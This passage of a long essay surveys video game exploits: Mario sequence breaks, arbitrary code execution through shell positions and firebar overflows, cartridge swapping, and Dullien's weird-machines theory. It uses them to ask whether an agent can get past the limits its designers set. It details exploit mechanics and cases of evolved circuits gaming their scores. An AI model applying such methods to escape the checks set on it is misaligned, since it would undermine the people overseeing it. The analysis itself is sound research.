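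Scott Buchanan, who publishes as pannenkoek2012, used the copies in a challenge to finish the game while pressing A, the jump button, as few times as possible. In January 2016, he published a way to complete the mission "Watch for Rolling Rocks", in the level Hazy Maze Cave, with "half" an A press. The player enters the level already holding A. This requires one press in a run of the level alone, but adds none to the total in a run of the whole game, because the player can keep holding the button from an earlier press.

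Mario can use the copies to get from one place in the level to another without passing through the space between. Suppose each of his four steps in a frame is 65,636 units long. After one frame he is four copies away and has moved 400 units relative to the level's layout. If he then moves back exactly four copies, he is in the real level, 400 units from where he started. He has skipped any wall or gap on the way, as long as there was a floor under the end of every step. Buchanan's run uses this kind of movement to get Mario to places he would otherwise have to jump to.

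Building up the speed takes most of the run. Karnofsky quotes the video's line about doing so for 12 hours, or about 1.3 million frames at the game's 30 frames per second. The whole method took 14.8 hours, and a 2017 version cut this to 5.4 hours. In 2023, Buchanan published a solution that used a different glitch and needed no A presses.

### What a trick opens and what stays closed

In all three games, the program followed its instructions and ran its checks, but the checks didn't prevent everything the designers expected them to. The designers of *Metroid Prime* seem to have assumed that only a player with the Boost Ball could reach the boots, and the designers of *Super Mario Bros.* seem to have assumed that anyone entering a warp pipe had scrolled the screen to the end. The programmers of *Super Mario 64* assumed that Mario would stay near the middle of the map. Each assumption held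 in ordinary play, so ordinary play gave little sign that the program didn't enforce it.

Sequence breaks and unplanned movement are good evidence for the first step of the argument about games and the world, that a game's workings often allow what its designers meant to exclude. They are much weaker evidence that a player who gets past the design can then do anything. A trick leads only to particular states of the game, and finding out which ones may take a lot of work.

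*Super Mario Bros.* has room for 256 world numbers, but the designers used only eight. According to Super Mario Wiki, World 36 is the only other one players can reach in the original versions without a cheat device, changes to the program or swapping cartridges with the power on. A player who gets through the wall can choose between World 36 and World 5 but can't write another number into the table. Making a console run new instructions takes far more control over memory. World 36 also doesn't help anyone finish the game, because it has no exit.

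The repeated floors of *Super Mario 64* have similar limits. TASVideos describes a jump that uses them to move Mario quickly to arbitrary places in the map, but only if he already has enough speed. One version of Ukikipedia's table of levels lists the repeated floors as reachable from the castle grounds but not from the castle's basement, upper floor or courtyard.

A "no" in such a table means nobody has found a way yet. Players thought a coin under the ground in one level was impossible to collect until Buchanan collected it in 2014. NE_Brian (2025) reported in *Super Mario Bros.: The Lost Levels Minus World levels found* that the speedrunner Kosmic had reached glitched levels in a game about four decades old.

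Some states that players can reach have no known use. In 2024, Sjmhrp, who makes tool-assisted runs, found that rounding errors can make a rolling log in *Super Mario 64* drift through a cliff. The trick repeats a 34-frame loop 2.8 million times over 36 days, and GamesRadar reports that it has no known purpose.

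## How players make a console run new code

The tricks in *Metroid Prime*, *Super Mario Bros.* and *Super Mario 64* leave the console running the game's own program. In *arbitrary code execution*, the player writes new instructions into the console's memory by playing, then makes the console run them.

The same byte can serve as an object's position or as an instruction. To run new code, the player must arrange objects so that their positions form useful instructions, and make the processor jump to the memory where the game stores those positions.

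### Writing instructions with shells

*Super Mario World* (1990), for the Super Nintendo, normally ends when Mario beats his enemy Bowser and the credits roll. The program uses a single byte, the *game mode*, to track what it should show. One value stands for a level in progress, another for the map, and several for parts of the credits. The program acts on this byte without checking whether anyone has beaten Bowser. In the *credits warp*, the player skips to the credits by changing the byte from inside one of the first levels. According to freek.dev's *Reprogramming Super Mario World*, the mode went from 20 (normal play) to 28 (midway through the credits) in a well-known 2015 run.

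The game has 12 slots for moving objects and stores their horizontal positions side by side in a table. Each entry is one byte, so the numbers restart from zero every 256 pixels. *All Five Games (SMAS+SMW) ACE*, a players' guide to a later version of the trick, shows most clearly how to fill the table. The guide is for a cartridge that combines *Super Mario World* with four older Mario games. Its bytes differ from those in the 2015 run, but the principle is the same.

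The player rides Yoshi, a dinosaur who can hold a shell in his mouth. When Yoshi spits out a red shell, it turns into fire, and the shell's last position stays in the table. The player does this four times, standing at an exact pixel each time:

| Shell's position | Programmers' name for the instruction | What the processor does |
|---|---|---|
| 152 | TYA | Copies the number in register Y into register A |
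| 146 | STA | Stores the number in A at an address, which it looks up in the place given by the next byte |
| 61 | (part of the instruction above) | Looks in place 61, which always contains the address 256 |
| 96 | RTS | Goes back to where it was before it came to the table |

The game stores its mode at address 256. The buttons held down on another controller have just formed an instruction that puts 32 in register Y. Mode 32 is partway through the credits, so writing that value to address 256 makes the game jump to that point.

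A small mistake ruins the program. If the last position were 97 instead of 96, the last byte would be an addition instruction, and the processor would continue into whatever came next in the table. The shells also have to go into the right slots. A new object takes the highest free slot, so the player first fills the higher slots by making other enemies appear.

### Getting the processor to the table

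In the 2015 run, the processor leaves the game's program because Yoshi eats Chargin' Chuck, an enemy dressed as an American football player. Hackaday explains that each object has a marker for whether it acts as a power-up, like the mushroom that makes Mario grow. Chuck happens to be marked as a power-up, but this normally makes no difference because a second marker prevents Yoshi from eating him.

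The player uses a coin to get around the second marker. Yoshi starts to eat the coin, and at the same moment Mario jumps off Yoshi's back and collects it. The program then records Yoshi as holding whatever is in a certain slot, but the slot is empty. If a Chuck appears just then, he takes that slot, and the program treats him as already in Yoshi's mouth. It tries to apply his power-up effect, but he has none, so the processor jumps to an area with no proper instructions.

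The game usually crashes at this point. According to *Super Mario World "Credits Warp"* (Bramus, 2015), the player avoids the crash by placing a P-switch (a block that Mario can carry) at an exact pixel and making two pieces of broken block disappear at the right height. The processor reads these positions as code instead of running into random values, and the shells' positions then start the credits.

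The guide to the later version gives the whole path, from a mushroom to the table of positions:

1. Earlier tricks have set the number for Mario's power-up state to 21, which the game never uses. When he touches a mushroom, the program looks up the routine for state 21 in a list that is too short, and reads past the end.
2. The value it finds there sends the processor to memory that holds drawing data. The leftover data of a vanished shell reads as a jump.
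3. The jump lands in the middle of one of the game's own instructions. Read from that point, the bytes send the processor to the drawing data of a white splat.
4. The splat's data reads as a jump to an address stored elsewhere, in two bytes that hold the falling speeds of two bits of eggshell. The player has arranged for these speeds to be 24 and 66.
5. Together they make the address where the console reports which buttons the players are pressing. Four controllers with buttons held down supply the next few instructions, which put 32 into Y and call the table of positions.

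### From 100 seconds to nearly three hours

Masterjun, who makes tool-assisted speedruns, had reached the credits this way before anyone did it by hand. In the notes to one early run on TASVideos, the key object is again a P-switch. Its horizontal position is 76, its height is 24 and its picture number is 66. In that order, the three bytes form an instruction to jump to the controllers. The player can set the first two by moving the switch but can hardly affect the third, so the trick needed an object whose picture number was already 66.

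The controllers supplied eight bytes per frame, but the instructions for starting the credits took 11. Masterjun used some of the eight bytes to make the processor wait for the next frame, when new button presses would supply more instructions. A player can spread a program over many frames this way, so its length hardly matters.

*Submission #4156* (Masterjun, 2014) uses the same opening of about 100 seconds, but its purpose is to show what else the console will do once the player controls it, so it never finishes the game. The run lasts 2 minutes 25 seconds. In January 2014, a machine called TASBot played it on a real console at Awesome Games Done Quick, a charity speedrunning event, sending up to 48 bytes of new instructions per frame.

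A year later, in January 2015, the player SethBling did the credits warp by hand on an original console in 5 minutes 59.6 seconds. Hackaday credits the method to another player, Jeffw356, who had used it on an emulator. Doomsday31415, BrunoVisnadi and Masterjun (2019), in *Submission #6432*, credit Masterjun with discovering that Yoshi can eat a Chuck. freek.dev soon added that Carlsagan42 had finished in under two minutes. On 30 January 2018, SethBling took 54 seconds, with buttons held down on four controllers, according to Key (2018), in *Speedrunner 'Beats' Super Mario World Within A Minute*. The previous record was 1 minute 13 seconds. Video titles collected under *super mario world* suggest that the record has since fallen to 41.35 seconds.

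Many of Hackaday's readers refused to call this beating the game, and one compared it to reprogramming a speedometer to read 1,000 miles an hour. Others replied that the runners had agreed that reaching the end credits counts as finishing.

SethBling also used the method to code a complete game inside *Super Mario World* with only the cartridge, an original console and a controller. Digital Trends describes him as the first person to do so.

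*Submission #10588* (IgorOliveira66X, 2026), a tool-assisted run of 2 hours 42 minutes submitted to TASVideos on 16 July 2026, is the longest demonstration so far. Mario gets a new name and colours, and the buttons on the second controller give him any power-up, endless jumps or protection from death. IgorOliveira66X first put new instructions in unused memory just after a routine that the game runs constantly. Later, a new main loop replaces the game's own, and the third and fourth controllers can then write four bytes per frame while the first two are still used to play. The run also adds music from another game, a payload of 48,959 bytes, which takes nearly three and a half minutes to input at that rate.

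IgorOliveira66X started the project without knowing some of the basics and got help from ChatGPT, which wrote all the code for installing the music. The maker prepared the music files and tested the result.

This kind of control lets players make the console do nearly anything it is capable of, far more than any sequence break or movement trick allows. But "arbitrary" code is still limited to instructions that the processor understands and the memory has room for. IgorOliveira66X had to remove four songs to fit in a fifth. The game also froze on the way to the credits when the new music was installed, so the original sound program had to be restored before the end.

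### A crash in the last level

On 13 March 2025, a player called Luigi's Sidekick posted a clip of the Japanese *Super Mario Bros. 2*, known elsewhere as *The Lost Levels*, crashing in its final level, 8-4. GamesRadar+'s *Super Mario Bros 2 player crashes the game, casually posts the clip* reports that speedrunners took a couple of weeks to notice. Simplistic6502 found the clip on 28 March and began investigating the cause. By 1 April, alexyweb, threecreepio and colleagues (2025) had a complete tool-assisted run, *Submission #9613*.

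The cause is a fault in how the program stores large enemies. A long firebar, a rotating row of fireballs, takes up two places in the list of enemies. If the list has no room for the second half, the program keeps searching past the end until it finds a byte that is zero, and writes there. The first time this happens, it changes a byte the game doesn't use. The second time, it can change the type number of a green Koopa, a turtle whose type is 0. The Koopa becomes an enemy of type 132, which doesn't exist. When the program looks up the routine for type 132, it reads past the end of another list and makes the processor jump to an address in working memory.

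The processor reaches the point in memory just before the two bytes that record the buttons pressed on the two controllers. Those two bytes and the zero after them form one instruction, "jump to the address stored in memory location 141". Locations 141 and 142 hold the horizontal positions of two of Mario's fireballs. If the fireballs are at 129 and 170, the address is inside the routine for touching the axe at the end of the last castle, so the game's ending starts.

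The trick doesn't save much time, because the only known place to do it is the last level. In February 2026, HappyLee, web2000 and colleagues shortened the run slightly in *Submission #10211*, making it 19.25 seconds faster than the fastest ordinary tool-assisted run. The TASVideos judge first thought the new run should replace the ordinary record. Staff and users disagreed, and he accepted it as a separate category, because jumping straight to the end is a different kind of achievement even when it saves only seconds.

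### The original game, 40 years on

*Super Mario Bros.* has the same fault in its program. In April 2025, alexyweb and colleagues thought it was harmless there because no level had the right enemies in the right places. They added that even if one did, the cartridge version would probably crash. One of them, threecreepio, was confident that there was no way to use the fault but looked for one anyway. The players found one, and they describe how in an account published on TASVideos around the end of March 2026.

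The team used the version that Nintendo sold on disk for the Famicom, the Japanese edition of the console. The disk version's Minus World differs from the cartridge's. The program reads some of its own code as a list of enemies there, which fills the level with Bowsers. A Bowser takes up two places, as a long firebar does. The team needed one more enemy to fill the list at the right moment, and the only one available was a Goomba that always walked the wrong way. But after a player finishes the game, the next playthrough replaces Goombas with Buzzy Beetles, which turn to face the player when they land. If Mario waits on the right, the beetle walks over to Bowser and takes the last place.

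In this game, the second overflow changes the byte that records what Mario is doing, such as jumping or climbing. Its normal values are 0 to 3, and the overflow makes it 132. The processor then jumps to the graphics chip's addresses, where what it reads depends on what the chip is doing at that instant. Another member of the team, 100th_Coin, had been studying this behaviour to help people write emulators. He worked out that about half the time the processor would read the same byte three times in a row, and that this byte would be the height of a nearby Blooper, a squid that the player can lead up or down.

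So the player can choose one instruction, made of three identical bytes. threecreepio checked about 20 candidates for useful effects. One of them, with Luigi as the player, changes a byte in the routine that moves mushrooms and other power-ups. The player presses reset, starts level 3-1 and hits a block with a power-up in it. When the power-up has finished rising, the altered routine leaves a stray byte where the processor's return address should be. The processor returns to the wrong place and executes the contents of working memory until it reaches the controller inputs. Twelve frames of button presses, each supplying one instruction, then set the current world to 8 and register a win for Mario.

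Many people first heard of the trick from the press. Kotaku and Time Extension's *It's A Glitch That Makes Anything Possible* both say it is slower than ordinary play, but neither mentions the disk. HotHardware's *New Super Mario Bros Ace Trick Discovered After 40 Years* mentions it and gives a time of 5 minutes 15 seconds, about 30 seconds behind the world record.

The players confirm both limits in their account, though they don't give HotHardware's figures. Their run is slower than the fastest ordinary tool-assisted run, mainly because the player has to finish the game once before the setup can start. It also depends on the disk version, because the Famicom copies a disk game into writable memory, where the Blooper's instruction can alter the program. A cartridge keeps the program in chips that the console can only read. People had already run their own code in the cartridge version, but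 only by swapping cartridges partway through.

A third limit, which is in the account but not in the news reports, is that the run doesn't always work on a real console. The processor and the picture chip keep time separately, and the way their clocks line up changes each time someone switches the console on. The team had at least three successes on original hardware, but many consoles have an older picture chip on which the trick can't work at all.

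The speedrunner Kosmic, who brought the team together, told Polygon that the glitch "makes anything possible", as Kotaku reports. That is fair as a description of what the disk version's memory can hold. It has not yet made anyone faster at *Super Mario Bros.*

### Three conditions

All of these exploits need the same three things:

1. **A way to divert the processor.** Something has to send it outside the instructions that the programmers wrote for it. In the cases above, this was usually a lookup past the end of a list.
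2. **Memory whose contents the player controls.** The processor has to arrive at bytes that the player has chosen, or at least get to them without crashing on the way.
3. **A machine that will execute that memory.** The hardware has to accept those bytes as instructions even though the game stored them as positions, speeds or button presses.

A crash is often a sign that the first condition has been met, but it is weak evidence for the other two. Luigi's Sidekick accidentally diverted the processor and got only an error message. The cartridge version of the Minus World doesn't meet even the first condition, because the wrong number only makes the program load the wrong level.

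For the second condition, very little control can be enough. threecreepio also built a set of tools for taking over *Super Mario Bros.* completely, and the player enters the first stage into memory one bit per frame. That stage is a short loop that reads further instructions from a controller, which makes everything after it much quicker to enter. But the bytes that the player can't control may get in the way. On one of the team's earlier attempts, the processor came within 20 bytes of the stored button presses but never reached them, because the bytes in between always sent it back or crashed it. The final version can't use level 1-1, because the number for its mountain scenery is also an instruction that freezes the processor.

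Old consoles meet the third condition almost completely. The tool-assisted *Super Mario World* run by Doomsday31415 and colleagues sends the processor to addresses with no memory behind them, where it executes whatever value last passed along its wires. The same approach works on *Super Mario Bros. 3*, as Hackaday's *Arbitrary Code Execution Is In Another Castle!* describes, and on *Yoshi's Island*, according to Yoshi's Island Speedrunning Wiki's *ACE*. Kotaku also lists *The Wind Waker*, *Final Fantasy* and several Pokémon games.

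Nobody has yet made many other old games run new code, usually because nobody has found a diversion that sends the processor somewhere useful. Modern systems are harder to exploit because their makers have deliberately worked against each of the conditions. Many programming languages now check that a lookup stays inside its list, which prevents the most common diversion. Operating systems load programs at unpredictable addresses, so an attacker who can divert the processor may not know where to send it. Most importantly, modern processors can mark an area of memory as data only. If the processor tries to fetch an instruction from such an area, for example a table of positions, the hardware blocks it and the operating system normally shuts the program down. These defences sometimes fail, but a player would have to defeat several at once, whereas *Super Mario World* had none.

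Luigi's Sidekick was playing *The Lost Levels* on a Nintendo Switch, which runs such old games in an emulator. The emulator imitates the old processor, which executes anything it is given, so the exploit can work inside the game. But it gives the player control of only the emulated 1980s console. To control the Switch itself, the player would need a separate fault in the emulator, and the three conditions would apply again to the Switch.

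Marking memory as data-only doesn't prevent every shortcut to the credits. TASVideos' *NEW CREDITS WARP WITHOUT ACE FOUND BY AMARATICANDO* describes a way to finish *Super Mario World* in which the processor never leaves the game's own program. The player makes the game use a slot number far beyond the real ones for the object in Yoshi's mouth. When the game next writes to that slot, it overwrites the game mode. No new code runs, so the shortcut would still work on a console that couldn't execute its table of positions.

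## The gap between design and machine, from program to hardware

The *Super Mario World* shortcut in which the processor never leaves the game's own program gets Mario to the credits without running any new code. So a glitch must be able to give a player something besides control over code. *Weird machines, exploitability, and provable unexploitability* (2017), by the security researcher Thomas Dullien, offers an explanation that covers this shortcut, the credits warp, and attacks on ordinary software. In his account, a glitch puts the machine in a state its makers never planned for, and the existing inputs then lead to new states.

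### Designed states and weird states

Dullien begins with the machine that the programmers wanted. He describes it as a *finite-state machine*, which is a list of states plus a table of what happens in each state for each possible input. Formally it has seven parts:

- a set of states, Q
- a starting state, i
- a set of final states, F
- a set of possible inputs, Σ
- a set of possible outputs, Δ
- a function δ that gives the next state for each state and input
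- a function σ that gives the output for each state and input

Any program on a computer with limited memory fits this description, although the table would usually be far too long to write out.

The programmers have a general-purpose processor, so they write a program that makes it imitate the machine they want. The intended machine is an exact version of the intended design, and the processor running the program is the implementation.

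Each designed state corresponds to a set of processor states that can represent it. For example, a program that remembers five passwords can store them in any order without changing what it remembers. In the other direction, many processor states represent no designed state at all. Dullien sorts all the processor's states into three kinds:

- A *sane* state represents a state of the intended machine.
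- A *transitory* state occurs while the processor is carrying out a designed change. It always leads to the intended next state, whatever the user does in the meantime.
- A *weird* state is any other state.

A processor in a weird state usually keeps running, because nothing in the program checks for it. It applies instructions meant for designed states to a state outside the design, and the result is often another weird state. Dullien calls this process a *weird machine*. It starts in the weird state that somebody has brought about, each input acts as one of its instructions, and it stops if the processor gets back to a sane or transitory state. The expression goes back to a talk in 2009, according to Dartmouth's *What are Weird Machines?*

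Dullien defines an exploit in terms of *security properties*, which are statements about inputs and outputs that should be true of the intended machine. For example, a security property might say that nobody can get a secret out of the machine without the password. An exploit is a sequence of inputs to the weird machine that makes such a statement false. The attacker first gets the program into a suitable sane state, then moves it from there into a weird state, and then sends the inputs that violate the security property.

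### A door with 252 extra states

Suppose a small program controls a sliding door. The designers want four states: shut and locked (0), shut and unlocked (1), half open (2) and fully open (3). The program stores the current state's number in one byte, so 252 of the byte's 256 values don't correspond to any state in the design.

Anyone can press the Open and Close buttons, but only the caretaker has a key:

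- The key changes 0 to 1.
- Open adds one, unless the byte is 0 or 3.
- Close subtracts one, unless the byte is 0.
- The motor and the bolt follow the last two binary digits of the byte, which are enough to count from 0 to 3.

The security property is that a locked door stays shut until the caretaker uses the key. With these instructions, the byte never leaves the range 0 to 3, and the property holds.

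Suppose the system has a fault that changes the byte from 3 to 4 when somebody presses both buttons at once while the door is fully open. The last two binary digits of 4 are 00, so the door slides shut and bolts. The caretaker sees a locked door and goes home. But the Open button still works, because it has no effect only when the byte is 0 or 3. One press changes the byte to 5 and draws back the bolt, and two more presses open the door completely.

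Further presses take the byte through 8, 9, 10 and so on up to 255, then back to 0. At 63 of the weird values (the multiples of 4 from 4 to 252), the door looks locked but opens for anyone who presses the button. After the double press, Open still adds one and Close still subtracts one, but they can now reach 256 values instead of four.

The designers could limit the damage by making Open do nothing when the byte is 3 or more, so that 4 is the only invalid value it can reach. But Close still subtracts one, so pressing it changes 4 to 3, and a door that looks locked slides fully open. A better repair is to check the byte after every press, before the motor moves, and change anything above 3 to 0. The double press still produces a 4, but the door ends up properly locked.

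| Version of the program | Values the byte can take | Can someone without the key open a locked door? |
|---|---|---|
| No fault | 4 | No |
| Double-press fault | 256 | Yes |
| Fault, with Open doing nothing at 3 or more | 5 | Yes |
| Fault, with anything above 3 changed to 0 | 5 | No |

The last two versions reach the same number of values, but only one is safe. Safety depends on where the buttons lead from the weird value.

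The example covers only one byte. A state in Dullien's sense includes all of the memory and the processor's place in the program, so a real program has far more weird states than this door.

### Two programs with the same design

In *On Seeing Through and Unseeing*, the essayist Gwern describes the skill of finding such paths as "unseeing" the objects a system presents, such as walls and locks, and looking at the parts underneath. One example is the burglar Bill Mason, who wanted something from a hotel office with a closely guarded door. He broke into the suite next to it and cut through the back of the closet with a drywall knife.

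Gwern also makes a stronger claim, that unintended paths "must exist unless carefully engineered away", because the properties people rely on at a high level don't exist at the lower levels. Those properties are indeed missing there. Nothing in the number 4 makes a door locked or unlocked, so if the program doesn't preserve the difference, nothing in the byte will. But the lower level's lack of protection doesn't prove that some available sequence of inputs gets past the program.

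Dullien compares two small programs with the same design. Each stores up to 5,000 pairs of a password and a secret, both 32-bit numbers. A user sends a password and another number. If the password is new, the program saves the two as a pair. If the password is already stored, the program prints its secret and deletes the pair. The security property is that an attacker who doesn't know a password can do no better than guess, with about one chance in 4.3 billion per message.

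This comparison deliberately assumes a very powerful attacker. Besides sending messages, the attacker can stop the program once, flip any single bit in the memory that holds its data, and let it continue.

One program keeps its pairs in an *array*, a fixed row of places that it searches from the beginning. The other uses a *linked list*, in which each pair is stored with a third number, the address of the next pair. A second list links the free places, so the program can find one without searching the whole row.

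The linked-list program fails. The attacker first stores and retrieves a few pairs of their own, so that the memory around the defender's pair looks like this:

| Cells | Contents |
|---|---|
| 3, 4, 5 | An attacker's password, its secret, and the address of the next pair (6) |
| 6, 7, 8 | Another attacker's password, its secret, and an address |
| 9, 10, 11 | The defender's password, its secret, and an address |
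| 12 | The first free place |

The rest takes one flipped bit and two messages:

1. The attacker flips the last bit of the address in cell 5, which changes it from 6 to 7.
2. When the program follows that address, it treats cells 7, 8 and 9 as a password, a secret and an address. Cell 7 contains a secret that the attacker chose earlier, so the attacker sends that number as a password.
3. The program finds a match, prints cell 8 and deletes the supposed pair. Deleting a pair includes writing the address of the first free place, 12, into its third cell. That is cell 9, where the defender's password was.
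4. The defender's password is now 12. The attacker sends 12, and the program prints the defender's secret.

After the flipped bit, the program only searches, prints and deletes, as it does for any user.

The array program has no addresses to corrupt, and Dullien argues that the flipped bit is almost useless against it. He shows that an attacker without the flip could get the same result by sending at most 10,000 more messages. If the flip changes one bit of a stored password, for example, an attacker who knew the old password could have retrieved the secret and stored it again under the new one, while an attacker who didn't know the old password doesn't know the new one either.

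Some flips produce weird states, such as two pairs with the same password. In each case, the program either stays in a state of the same harmless kind or returns to a sane one, and it prints nothing that the attacker couldn't have got anyway. The extra messages are needed to put a pair in a particular place, which may mean filling up to 4,999 earlier places with dummy pairs and then emptying them.

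So the flip helps the attacker no more than about 10,000 extra guesses would, or roughly one chance in 430,000. Dullien makes a stronger claim, that the advantage is less than one bit. The arithmetic seems to support that only for attacks of at least 10,000 messages, but the attacker gains very little from the flip in either case.

The proof depends on several assumptions:

- The program has the security property as long as nobody corrupts its memory.
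- The attacker flips exactly one bit, once.
- The attacker can't touch the first seven memory cells, which serve as the processor's registers.
- The instructions are in a separate memory from the data, so the flip can't change the program.
- Two lemmas about which states the attacker can reach are correct. Dullien says they are easy to check against the code but doesn't prove them.

If the attacker can flip two bits, or one bit in a register, the proof no longer applies.

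Even with these limits, the comparison counts against the word "must" in Gwern's claim. The safe program is the simpler and slower of the two, not the more carefully engineered one, and it has no special defence against corrupted memory. Still, Dullien agrees with much of the spirit of the claim. He thinks that few programs can resist an exploit if the attacker has enough time to prepare it, and that complexity helps the attacker. I think the claim is a good expectation about large programs, but a poor premise for an argument that needs an unintended path in every system.

 

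In an earlier talk, *Understanding the fundamentals of attacks*, Dullien (2016) distinguishes provable correctness from non-exploitability. A program is provably correct if inputs alone can't bring it into a weird state. It is non-exploitable by a given attacker if every weird state that attacker can reach leads back to a harmless sane one. The door that changes anything above 3 to 0 isn't correct, because the double press still produces a 4, but nobody can exploit it with the buttons. A correct program can also be exploitable if the attacker can do more than supply inputs, for example by flipping a bit.

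### Reaching a state and computing anything

A system is *Turing-complete* if it can carry out any computation, given enough time and memory. Gwern's catalogue *Surprisingly Turing-Complete* lists systems that are Turing-complete by accident, and suggests that almost any sufficiently complex system may be Turing-complete unless someone has designed it not to be. Some papers on exploits have used Turing-completeness to show how powerful an attack is. Durusau (2018), in *Someone is wrong on the Internet*, quotes a post in which Dullien says this use of the term is wrong.

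The objection is that being able to compute is different from being able to reach a particular state. Dullien's talk gives the example of a program meant to simulate a simple Turing-complete machine. Its users can compute anything computable without breaking any security property. The faulty door's buttons, by contrast, can only count up and down, but that is enough to let someone through. Showing that an attack is powerful therefore requires showing which security property it breaks.

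The same distinction applies to the argument about games and the world. Even a proof that some physical system could compute anything would not show that an agent inside it could bring about a particular result.

### Changing the cartridge while the game runs

The weird states so far have mostly come from faults in programs, but Dullien also lists hardware faults as a source. One is Rowhammer, a weakness in memory chips that lets a program flip bits it has no access to by repeatedly reading nearby ones. Players of old games have also found ways to interfere with the hardware, the simplest of which is pulling out the cartridge.

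In Japan in the mid-1980s, there were rumours of a ninth world in *Super Mario Bros.* Legends of Localization's *Super Mario Bros. Translation Comparison*, which warns that some of its historical details may be wrong, recounts that a magazine reader claimed to have found the world after a nearby lightning strike. Shigeru Miyamoto, the game's creator, replied that such worlds were garbage data and that nobody had made any secret levels. Players later found a way to choose among 256 world numbers with a second game, *Tennis*:

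1. Start *Super Mario Bros.*, take the cartridge out with the power on, put *Tennis* in and press reset.
2. Play a little *Tennis* and walk around. Each step adds one to the world number.
3. Swap the cartridges back with the power still on, and press reset again.
4. Hold A and press Start, which normally continues from the last world reached.

The number of steps matters because *Tennis*, another early Nintendo game, stores it in the same byte that *Super Mario Bros.* uses for the world number. According to the forum thread *Famicom Super Mario Bros / Tennis cart swap trick*, *Super Mario Bros.* clears this part of memory when it starts, unless the stored score looks valid and the last byte of memory is 165. *Tennis* stores its score in the same place and uses the same last byte, so its data passes the check and the number survives. The check can't distinguish which game wrote the data.

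The designers of *Super Mario Bros.* could reasonably assume that the cartridge would stay in the console during play. The console doesn't enforce this, although a lock-out chip in the standard American model made swapping cartridges harder. Speedrunning leaderboards don't allow swapping cartridges with *Tennis*, according to a reply in the forum thread *Theory for potential timesave in Famicom version*.

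OnehundredthCoin, in *Submission #9626* (2025), takes swapping much further. The processor reads at most one byte from the cartridge per cycle, so if somebody changes the cartridge between two reads, the next byte comes from a different game. The run finishes *Super Mario Bros. 3* by building a 19-byte program this way, and none of the 16 cartridges involved contains the complete program. For instance, *BreakThru* supplies 160, the instruction to load the next byte into register Y, and *Super Mario Bros. 3* supplies that next byte, 128.

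The run lasts 30 cycles, or about 17 millionths of a second. A computer search found 101,405 sets of cartridges that would work, and OnehundredthCoin chose one with familiar games. Doing it by hand would mean moving cartridges at more than 500,000 miles an hour, so the submitted run exists only in a custom-written emulator. But another player, Decrazyo, built a board that switches electronically between five cartridges. He used it on a real console to perform a related nine-cycle run that starts from the reset button. OnehundredthCoin takes this as good evidence that the longer run would work too. It confirms the method, but not the longer run's particular sequence.

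An emulator also implements a design, and it can behave differently from the console it imitates. In a 2023 run on TASVideos, OnehundredthCoin used *Super Mario Bros. 3* to write instructions into memory and then swapped in *Super Mario Bros.* to execute them. On the way to those instructions, the processor jumped to an address with no memory behind it and took the value left on its wires as the next instruction. In the emulator, that value was 64, which led to the prepared code. On a real console, the previous instruction first shifted the value, halving it to 32, and the game crashed. OnehundredthCoin then arranged for the value to start at 128, so the console halved it to 64 and the run worked.

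### Heat and a flipped bit

In August 2020, players of *Dragon Quest III* found a glitch that involves saving the game and then quickly switching the console off and on while holding the reset button. The game can restart with the player's party at the highest possible statistics. Kotaku reports that the fastest runs had typically taken over an hour, and that the record soon fell to 22 minutes 7 seconds.

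The glitch doesn't always work, and players tried to improve their chances by changing the temperature of the console. Hitshee, one of the fastest players, used a hot plate to warm his to about 50 °C, and sometimes 80 °C. Temperature can affect how stable the memory is. But another player, baku_zero, cooled his console with ice packs, and Kotaku reported that it was unclear whether temperature was crucial to the record. The glitch is well established, but the evidence that heating helps is mostly the players' own experience. Someone later finished the game in under seven minutes by swapping cartridges instead, according to TheGamer.

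A better-known story about hardware is less certain still. During a *Super Mario 64* race, the player DOTA_Teabag saw Mario suddenly shoot to a higher part of the level. Hackaday's *Cosmic Ray Flips Bit, Assists Mario 64 Speedrunner* reports that pannenkoek2012 reproduced the jump in tests by changing a single bit of Mario's height. In hexadecimal, a compact way of writing binary numbers, the value went from C5837800 to C4837800. The game reads these as floating-point numbers, and the changed bit is in the part that sets the number's scale. Flipping it divides the height by four, from −4,207 to −1,051.75, which raises Mario by more than 3,000 units at once.

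The popular explanation is that a cosmic ray, a particle from space, hit the memory chip. The tests show that one flipped bit would be enough to cause the jump, but not what flipped it. Hackaday mentions electrical noise and other malfunctions as alternatives, and nobody had found a cause in the program. Dullien's attacker can pick a bit and flip it, but a player with a controller can only get lucky, so the jump was physically possible without being an option available to the player.

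### Circuits that nobody designed

Players who exploit the hardware beneath the program usually know a lot about the console. Gwern points out that a search with no theory of the system can also find such exploits, because it isn't limited by wrong assumptions. Two electronics experiments are good examples.

Adrian Thompson's *An Evolved Circuit, Intrinsic in Silicon, Entwined with Physics* (1997) describes an experiment on a chip made of small logic cells whose connections a computer can change by loading a string of bits. The circuit had to distinguish a 1 kilohertz tone from a 10 kilohertz tone using 100 cells in one corner of the chip. The computer started with random wirings, tested each on the real chip, and bred new wirings from the better ones, with small random changes, for thousands of generations. Thompson left out the clock, the regular pulse that engineers normally use to keep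 cells in step.

The final circuit did the task in a way that the chip's design would not suggest. Some cells had no connection through which they could affect the output, yet the circuit worked less well when Thompson held them at a fixed value. He suggested that they might influence the other cells through the power supply or electromagnetic effects. The circuit also did worse when he loaded the same wiring into a different part of the chip, although the cells there were identical by design.

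Jon Bird and Paul Layzell (2002) describe a similar search in *The Evolved Radio and Its Implications for Modelling the Evolution of Novel Sensors*. They wanted an oscillator, a circuit that produces a regular signal of its own, and searched through different ways of connecting transistors on a circuit board. Some high-scoring circuits weren't oscillators. They used the board's tracks as an aerial to pick up radio waves from nearby computers, then amplified them. The score measured the output signal, not its source, so a radio could score well as long as the computers were on.

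Neither result could have come from a simulation that contained only the parts and connections on the circuit diagram. The cells on Thompson's chip were supposed to affect one another only through their connections. That is a mechanic for somebody programming the chip, but for the engineers who made it, it is part of the intended design, and they can make the silicon behave that way only under certain conditions. Similarly, the rule that a byte keeps its value until an instruction changes it can be a mechanic for a game's programmers, but the memory chip's makers have to achieve it with electric charge, a steady power supply and a limited range of temperatures.

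The mechanics of one layer are therefore only a design for the layer beneath. Whether there is a lowest layer, and whether it has a design, is a question about physics. In a console, at least, someone with access to the hardware may be able to bypass a limit that no sequence of button presses can cross.

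## What it costs to find an unintended move

An unintended path is useful only to someone who has found it. Players first made the disk version of *Super Mario Bros.* run new code when the game was about 40 years old, although the fault had been in the program all along. Anyone who generalizes from speedrunning to other kinds of agent therefore needs to explain how players find such paths and what help they have.

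### How players search

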